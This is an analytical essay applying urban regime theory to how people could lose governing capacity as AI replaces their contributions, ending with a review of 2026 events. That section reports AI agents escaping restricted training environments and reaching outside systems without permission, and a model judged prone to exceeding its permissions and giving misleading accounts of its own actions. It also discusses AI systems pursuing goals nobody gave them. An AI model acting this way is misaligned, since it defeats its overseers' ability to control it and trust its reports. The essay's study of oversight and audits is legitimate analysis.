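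The main evidence offered for this argument comes from rentier states, which get most of their income from oil or another resource rather than from taxing their citizens. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, slightly above $8,000 a year, and both had autocrats who had ruled since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who made this comparison, attribute welfare spending in countries like Oman to rulers' fear of revolt.

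The comparison supports the first premise only in part. Oman's ruler didn't need to tax his subjects, yet he spent heavily on them, so a government can have political reasons to look after people who bring in little money. Retired people in rich democracies are another difficulty for the premise. They do little paid work, but they vote, and governments spend a great deal on their pensions and health care. A defender of the premise could reply that pensioners' working children want them looked after and expect the same treatment later. But that reply would be weaker in a country where hardly anyone worked.

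### How replaceable people could lose capacity

The third premise connects these claims with coalitions. On Crick's definition of politics, people who became less important to the community would get smaller shares of power. Nobody would have to exclude them. For example, a developer who once had to negotiate with a building workers' union could stop contacting it.

Votes are harder to replace because AI systems can't cast them. Atlanta's executives dealt with Black leaders largely because they needed votes, and as long as elections are fair, residents would keep some value to any coalition that has to win them. But elections only come every few years, and votes alone would not help much with agendas such as job training, which need employers to take part. Employers that can use AI systems instead of workers have little reason to do so.

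People can also lose the skills to act for themselves. Kulveit and colleagues call one version of this "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms and individuals stop investing in human skills that they expect machines to take over. Their point is about the economy, but it applies to public services too. Suppose a county dismisses its caseworkers and has an AI system decide who gets welfare. The system makes serious errors, some residents sue, and a judge orders the county to turn it off. The residents have won, but the county has nobody left who knows how to process claims. It must stop paying benefits, spend months hiring and training people, or ask the judge to let it turn the system back on.

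*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the same point about organizations that keep the authority to shut a system down but have no acceptable way to continue essential services afterward. It adds that people who intervene need enough information to recognize a problem and enough time to respond. A court victory doesn't provide that information or time. The county could have kept its capacity by retaining some caseworkers to handle a share of the claims, though this would have cost more.

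The fourth premise is in some tension with the first. If institutions respect people's rights largely because they need people, those rights may not last once the need has gone. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a government would then have less to lose by rolling back civil liberties. The argument therefore applies best to a period when laws and habits remain but some of the conditions that produced them have gone. Such a period could be long, since constitutions are hard to amend and judges and officials may believe in them. But in the worst outcomes Kulveit and colleagues describe, people would eventually lose the disputes too.

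### Who would lose capacity to whom

The argument can apply to three different situations. In the simplest, AI is a tool that human partners use. A city's planners, bankers and hospital managers get more done with fewer people, and the coalition's governing capacity may well rise. Workers and organizations whose contributions the tool replaces lose out to partners who already have money, land or authority. Stone's theory already covers this case, because it resembles a coalition finding a cheaper contractor.

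In the second situation, a few firms control AI that everyone else needs. *The Intelligence Curse* suggests that AI developers could collect rents from the whole economy by selling machine labor to other companies and to governments. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) explores an outcome he considers unlikely but serious, in which human-level AI radically concentrates the global economy and breaks democratic institutions. Mayors, local businesses and residents would lose capacity to the suppliers. A mayor could invite the head of a hometown bank to lunch, but might have nothing to offer a distant company with thousands of other customers. The suppliers would have much less power if several companies sold equally good systems or a city could run one itself.

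In the third situation, AI systems act as partners and persistently pursue goals that no person gave them. Kulveit and colleagues criticize existing debate for often focusing on power passing to a small group of people, and argue that much of it could pass to AI systems instead. Some of these systems' work might be too fast and complex for people to oversee. Executives and officials would then lose capacity along with everyone else.

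| Case | Who loses capacity | Who gains it | Whose refusal could stop a project |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI as a tool of human partners | Workers and organizations whose contributions it replaces | Partners with money, land or authority | A human partner's |
| AI as a resource that a few firms control | Cities, local businesses and residents | The firms, and any government that controls them | A supplier's |
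| AI systems as partners with their own aims | People in general, including executives and officials | AI systems | An AI system's |

These cases can be hard to tell apart. If a system declines a task because the company that runs it has prohibited such tasks, the refusal is the company's, and the case belongs in the second row. It would belong in the third row only if the company could not get the system to do the work either.

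Capacity can also disappear without anyone gaining it, because the cooperation it depends on can stop. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) likewise argues that people can lose control even if AI doesn't gain it, and focuses on what people can no longer do. Kulveit and colleagues think institutions could drift away from human interests even while each AI system did what its users asked, which someone looking only for a winner would miss.

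### Whether AI could give ordinary groups more capacity

An AI system that can replace residents' work for a bank may also replace some of what residents needed from the bank. A tenants' association that could never afford an architect, an accountant or a lawyer might get much of the same help from an AI system for very little money. This is perhaps the most serious objection, because it accepts that AI can replace people's contributions but denies that ordinary people would end up with less capacity.

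The invented coalition from the discussion of measurement shows what the objection depends on. After its bank and university left, it had 1 each in authority, money and expertise, and 2 in participation, and could only maintain routine services. If AI raises its expertise to 3, the coalition still can't do more, because every other agenda needs more money than it has. If AI also halves what each agenda costs, the coalition can repair rental housing as well. If AI cuts costs by two-thirds, the coalition can do everything it could do before its partners left.

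The objection is therefore strongest for goals that mainly require skilled work, such as getting legal advice or designing a school. It is weaker for goals that need land or materials, since a group with perfect plans for a clinic still needs a place to build it. *The Intelligence Curse* predicts that land, energy and computing equipment will keep their value when human labor doesn't.

AI could also help people more with projects than with disputes. If a tenants' association and its landlord both get better legal help, neither may win more often. *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, predicts arms races of this kind in legal services. But if the tenants use the same system to plan repairs, they keep the benefit even if the landlord has it too. Ordinary groups might then accomplish more without winning more disputes, which is nearly the reverse of what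 the argument predicts.

Kulveit and colleagues, like Drago and Laine, think people could still keep their governing capacity. Kulveit and colleagues propose developing AI delegates that could represent people's interests faithfully and keep up with competitors. Drago and Laine want to spread decentralized technology that keeps people economically relevant. They consider institutional reforms unstable on their own, because people could be losing their economic importance while the reforms were still under way.

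### Whether elected governments could share out what AI produces

People who keep their votes could elect a government that taxes AI companies and gives the money to residents. Norway has done something similar with oil. According to *The Intelligence Curse*, Norway's sovereign wealth fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 for each resident. A few years before companies struck oil in Norway, Rokkan wrote that resources decide there. Norwegian voters have since kept considerable control over how the country uses its oil.

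Drago and Laine accept Norway as an example but doubt that many countries could follow it. Norway was already a stable democracy with an honest and competent bureaucracy when it found oil. They cite a 2019 study which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those already fairly democratic did not. This is more encouraging for established democracies than Drago and Laine's general argument suggests. However, Norway gets only about 30 per cent of its state revenue from oil. It still needs its citizens to work and pay taxes, so its example can't show how a government would treat people if it needed neither their work nor their taxes.

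Kulveit and colleagues object that redistribution moves the problem from the economy to the state. People who live on government payments rely on a government that depends less on them. Money that officials award case by case would work like Stone's small opportunities. But a payment that everyone receives by right gives officials much less influence, and neighbors could pool their payments to start a clinic.

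Giving everyone shares in AI companies wouldn't necessarily give people lasting power either. Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs.

A stronger version of the objection comes from urban theory. If a city government could use AI systems to design buildings, manage projects and train workers, it would need fewer private partners, and elections might decide more of what it does. Dahl's assumption that governments can carry out popular policies would then be more accurate than it was in New Haven. More agendas would be like Zeidler's annexations in Milwaukee or Rotterdam's safety program.

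This would help residents only if they could still make the government follow their wishes. A mayor who needed neither bankers nor city workers would have less reason to listen to residents between elections. If the city had to rent its AI systems from one or two firms, it would be replacing many partners with fewer who were harder to bargain with. Public ownership of some computing equipment might help, as ownership of the airport helped Maynard Jackson, but the city would still depend on whoever supplied the chips and electricity.

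### Whether the contest is really among people

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea that AI is an agent that determines its own future, and are more concerned about people and organizations using it for their own ends. According to the Carnegie Endowment's summary of an interview with Kapoor, he thinks even capable systems cannot wield power in the world without human and institutional choices. On this view, the phrase "disputes with AI systems" is misleading, and people should ask who owns the systems and profits from them.

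This objection seems right about the first two cases, in which people gain capacity at other people's expense, but it doesn't show that the loss is unimportant. Whether a machine or a landlord has become more powerful makes little difference to a tenant who can't get a clinic built. The distinction does affect the remedy, however. Competition law or public ownership could weaken a dominant supplier, but neither would help much against a system that its own supplier could not direct.

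Whether the third case is possible depends on what AI systems become able to do. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep control, and think that doing so requires no scientific breakthrough. Kulveit and colleagues reply in effect that human choices could lead to the third case without anyone intending it. Each company might hand over more decisions to AI systems because its competitors had done so, even if all would have preferred to wait.

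### Slow adoption and organized resistance

*AI as Normal Technology* also gives a reason to expect enough time to adapt. In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor restated their thesis that AI affects society when people put it to use, rather than when a laboratory develops it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on their work, Narayanan separates four stages: new methods, products built on them, early adoption by individuals, and adaptation by organizations. Laws, habits and institutions slow the later stages, and a better model doesn't remove these obstacles.

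They support this with figures on AI use at the time. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11 per cent in 2023 to 12 per cent in 2024. These figures are good evidence that people can have access to a tool and not use it, but weaker evidence about later years. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, especially if AI systems learn to improve themselves.

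A reply titled *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that effects may be gradual at first but not stay gradual. The history of city coalitions suggests a different difficulty, which is that gradual change gives people time to adapt but may give them no single event to organize around. Hometown executives withdrew from civic life over about twenty years, and many cities still found no equivalent replacement. Slow adoption would help most if people used the time to maintain skills and build organizations before they needed them.

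The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes accounts like Kulveit and colleagues' for leaving out much of how societies respond to technology. He argues that the feedback loops in these accounts only make matters worse, and that society slides towards catastrophe in them without meaningful opposition. He expects people to interpret what is happening, form movements and fight over it, possibly well before the technology they fear arrives. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door that people then decide whether to walk through.

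Atlanta's history supports Jedlička on the importance of conflict, since the sit-ins and the failed transit vote of 1968 forced established leaders to change their terms. Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but they expect companies that profit from AI to use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion. Jedlička is probably right that this leaves out many ways the process could stop or reverse. His objection counts mainly against the second premise, since a movement might prevent institutions from replacing people. It counts less against the conclusion, which already allows that people might win many such fights. A movement that kept AI out of the county's welfare office would preserve the caseworkers' jobs and skills, whereas one that won only after the county had dismissed them would face a much harder task.

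### Whether this would be a regime

Calling any of these arrangements an urban regime could easily stretch the concept. In the first case, a city might well have a regime, but its members would be the people who use AI, and the systems would be among their resources. In the second, a company that supplies software would become a governing partner only if it also helped pursue a shared agenda and kept doing so after a change of mayor, as Mossberger and Stoker's criteria and the duration test require.

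The third case is the hardest to fit. An AI system would be a partner rather than a useful machine only if it could withhold a resource on its own account. If it merely produced what its owner requested, calling it a coalition member would create one of Sartori's cat-dogs.

The two accounts also differ in scale. Stone wrote about cities, which can't print money or raise armies and have little control over where investors go. Kulveit and colleagues write mostly about national states and whole economies. The concepts of "coalition" and "governing capacity" can apply at both scales because they assume less than "urban regime" does, but findings about Atlanta's executives don't necessarily apply to national states or whole economies.

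Stone also assumed that elected officials and private owners need each other. If AI systems eventually supplied nearly everything an agenda required, that need would disappear, and a theory of how people bargain over it would have little to explain. The theory is more useful for a period in which AI systems have replaced some contributions but people still control others, because a researcher can then ask who still needs whom.

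## What the evidence of 2025 and 2026 shows about human capacity alongside AI

In late September 2026, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, stopped training and evaluating its most capable AI models and decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Both decisions would count as wins in a record of visible disputes, because people wanted to hold an AI system back and succeeded. They are weaker evidence of governing capacity, which depends on whether those people could then achieve their purpose in holding the systems back.

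### Who could stop the training

OpenAI's pause came after its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, got out of restricted environments and reached outside systems without permission. It was the second pause in a few months. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) describes the earlier one, which affected only some of the training. According to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, OpenAI added safeguards and resumed on October 1 but announced this only on October 23.

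GPT-6.1 Astra failed OpenAI's own tests. Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026) reports that Saachi Jain, who heads safety systems at the company, said the model did not meet the required standard for staying within its limits and permissions. It was also more prone to give misleading accounts of what it had done. This is a serious problem for supervision, because people who rely on a system's own reports may never learn that they need to step in.

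OpenAI made both decisions internally. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass before each new stage of use. An internal Safety Advisory Group may review the conclusions, with oversight from a committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company.

Outsiders had weaker means. METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that evaluate AI safety, reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system on October 22, three weeks after training had resumed. Their findings could embarrass OpenAI or help it, but the two organizations apparently had no power to keep the training from restarting. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, was in a stronger position. The law firm Baker Botts expects the commission's investigation of several AI companies to compel executives to testify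 and hand over documents (*Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026). But such an investigation mostly establishes what has already happened.

The system's owners therefore prevailed. OpenAI told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, but none had the power over its training that Black voters had over Atlanta's rail plan.

OpenAI's own goal was to keep developing powerful models without further escapes, and it had much of what that required, including the engineers, the computers and the authority to cut training off from the internet. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* says the company will keep this block until it considers its safeguards adequate. OpenAI also used a vast amount of computing power to run AI agents that searched its training environment for weaknesses.

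The agents found many weaknesses, so the company gained capacity. But people now depend on AI systems for some of the knowledge they need to control AI systems. This need not be dangerous if somebody else can check the results, and METR and Redwood's findings suggest that outside examiners could still contribute.

### Slowing down a whole industry

A company that pauses alone may lose ground to its competitors. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI said that the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it didn't know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Atlanta's downtown executives had their own organization to deal with free riding, but AI companies had only begun to look for a solution.

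Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, delayed its next model too. *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that the company moved the start of pretraining, the long and expensive first stage of building a model, from November to January at the earliest. Dozens of engineers who had worked on making models more capable switched to safety, security and related work, and more than 100 other employees were in the process of moving. The transfers are better evidence of capacity than the delay, because they show people's time going towards a goal. But the count so far is Anthropic's own, and it doesn't show what those people have accomplished. Smaller research projects also continued, which will make up for some of the lost time.

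Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a six-week delay very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'*. If he is right, a company that repeatedly delayed that long would fall behind unless the others also delayed. He concluded that only a law could secure widespread compliance.

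OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. They suggested measuring this with perplexity and other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts what comes next in a text, and lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, about as uncertain as someone choosing among ten equally likely continuations.

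The proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits, but it shows how much outsiders would have to be able to do first. OpenAI published a series of its perplexity figures, but InfoCom reports that they come from the company's internal code and that nobody else can verify them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that figures from different laboratories are hard to compare and that perplexity misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Even a regulator with full legal authority to enforce a limit would depend on the companies to learn whether one of them had crossed it.

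### Who would audit the companies

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its four commitments. Each company is to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, have an external auditor or evaluator assess the controls, and make an independent board committee responsible for seeing that problems get fixed.

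People who wanted outside checks on AI companies could reasonably call this a success, but Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the accord isn't legally binding, has no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of supervising it. The accord doesn't name the auditors or specify in detail what they must test. The companies will work out standards at regular meetings among themselves.

After the companies met with officials on December 3, the White House said that each company would hire an external auditor by the end of the month, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports. The companies also committed to minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027, and would aim to have a board committee review compliance by the same day. These commitments are real progress from a one-page statement, and the dates give observers something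 definite to check.

The companies supply nearly everything the accord needs. They will choose and hire the auditors, which they can easily afford, since Anthropic alone raised $81.3 billion in its November public offering. They also hold most of the expertise. Mondaq observes that they may know more about the technology than regulators and other outsiders do, which makes independent checks both more important and harder to arrange. Companies in other industries also routinely hire their own auditors, but those auditors usually work to standards their clients didn't write.

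Stone would probably recognize this arrangement. Public officials contributed attention and the prestige of the White House, and private partners contributed the resources. A company that lost interest could stop cooperating and face little more than bad publicity.

Illinois has tried to remove that choice with SB 315, which requires annual audits starting in 2028. A legal duty doesn't lapse when a company's management changes its mind, and the delay leaves some time to train auditors. But as with Oakland's policy on small schools, adoption is only the first step. The law's supporters will need people who can examine an advanced AI system and officials who can tell a thorough audit from a superficial one. If the companies employ most of those people and can pay them more, the public could learn very little from the audits even if everyone obeys the law.

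Amodei's proposals address part of this difficulty. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he names five principles for federal legislation, including required testing and embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside a company with access much like an employee's. He says Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. Government agencies or licensed independent bodies would carry out the audits, and the government could block a model it judged too dangerous. Embedded evaluators might learn much that a visiting auditor would miss, but they would depend on the company's goodwill until a law protected their access.

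Amodei has a stake in the law he supports, because it would regulate the company he leads. Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson has warned that companies may use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep out competitors. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that safety experts think the proposals are too weak to stop the most dangerous advances, and describes a bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligent AI outright.

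According to The Business Times, the Democrats' sweeping victories in the November midterm elections made some kind of safety law more likely. Voters may have given Congress the authority to act. A ban would need less cooperation from the companies than a system of audits, but detecting violations would take much of the same expertise as auditing.

### How much of the research AI leads

The companies that people want to audit are also handing more of their work to AI. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development as of August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, though people still supervised this work. Anthropic used its own models to rate who led the work, so both the work and the rating depend on Claude.

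A rise this steep in six months is hard to dismiss, even if the exact figure is unreliable. But AI's share alone doesn't show whether people are doing less. Suppose people at a company lead 100 projects in February. If they still lead 100 in August and AI leads another 35, AI's share is 35/135, or about 26 per cent, and people are leading as many projects as before. If the total instead stays at 100 and people lead only 74, AI's share is about the same, but people have handed over about a quarter of their work and may be losing practice at it.

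Even the more favorable case strains supervision, because the same people now have to oversee 35 projects on top of their own. If AI triples the computer code a team produces and the reviewers' hours stay the same, each line gets a third of the attention it got before. The reviewers still have the right to reject any of it, but they are less likely to notice what they should reject.

Other evidence suggests that people's contributions remain hard to replace. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions from two unpublished research projects. The agents did all the engineering. The researchers behind the original projects judged the resulting papers and rejected both. A further run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results.

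Two papers are a small sample, and researchers may be hard on work that treats their own question differently. The researchers were also unusually well qualified to judge because they had worked on the same questions, which makes the result less reassuring for the long run. If companies stop training people to do research because agents can do the engineering, they may eventually have fewer people who can tell that a paper is bad. Kulveit and colleagues worry about this kind of disinvestment in human skills, although two case studies can't show that it is happening.

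OpenAI's own measurements agree with Kirgis and colleagues' study. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed human intervention. Since this counts only the successes, the agents completed fewer than half of all such tasks without help. People were still supplying something the work required, which is evidence against the idea that AI has already made them dispensable where it is probably most advanced.

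These findings are compatible with Anthropic's 26 per cent figure, because a system can lead a project and still need people to step in when it fails. They only partly support the premise that AI can replace people's contributions. They concern a few thousand highly paid specialists at companies that control the AI systems, so they provide little evidence about what a town or a tenants' association could do.

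The September pause might have provided a better test of dependence. OpenAI stopped both training its most advanced models and using them internally, so its staff had to work without them for some days. Researchers need an interruption like this to find out what stops when a partner leaves. If the staff finished nearly as much as before, the company depended less on its models than talk of AI-led research suggests. A comparison would still be difficult because many people were presumably busy with security instead of their normal work.

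### Public agencies

Studies of AI in government have mostly measured how much time it saves. In the last three months of 2024, the British government gave about 20,000 civil servants an AI assistant for writing, summarizing and searching documents. In *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment*, the Government Digital Service (2025) found that users reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, or about 6 per cent of a seven-and-a-half-hour working day.

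The figure is self-reported. The Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own trial from the same period and found no robust evidence that the time saved had made the department more productive. People may have overestimated the savings, or spent the time on tasks of little value.

Neither result shows a gain in governing capacity. To gain capacity, an agency would have to use the saved time for something it couldn't do before, such as inspecting more rental housing. That may be hard when the time saved is a few minutes a day for each of thousands of people.

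The trials are equally weak evidence of loss. The assistant helped with documents, and the civil servants kept their jobs and continued to make the decisions. The invented county that dismissed its caseworkers would be a much harder case. A researcher could test whether a real agency was in that position by asking it to process a sample of claims every year with the system switched off. Changes in processing time and errors would show whether the staff were losing the ability to work without it.

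### Measures that are still missing

| Indicator of capacity | Evidence by early December 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Agendas completed | The accord's signatories have agreed to deadlines, the first on December 31 | Completed audits, and evidence that companies fixed what auditors found |
| Resources that partners contribute | Anthropic reports moving engineers to safety and security | The staff and budgets of independent evaluators and public agencies |
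| Cooperation that survives an election | The accord's signatories kept meeting after the midterms | A test under a different president |
| What stops if a partner leaves | OpenAI briefly withdrew its best models from its own staff | Output before, during and after the pause |
| Goals that people never got to pursue | No figures | Repeated interviews with residents and community groups |

The last row matters most for people outside the companies. Researchers could follow a few dozen tenants' associations and similar groups for several years, recording which goals each group considered, which it dropped and who agreed to help. The study would have to begin before the groups lose their partners.
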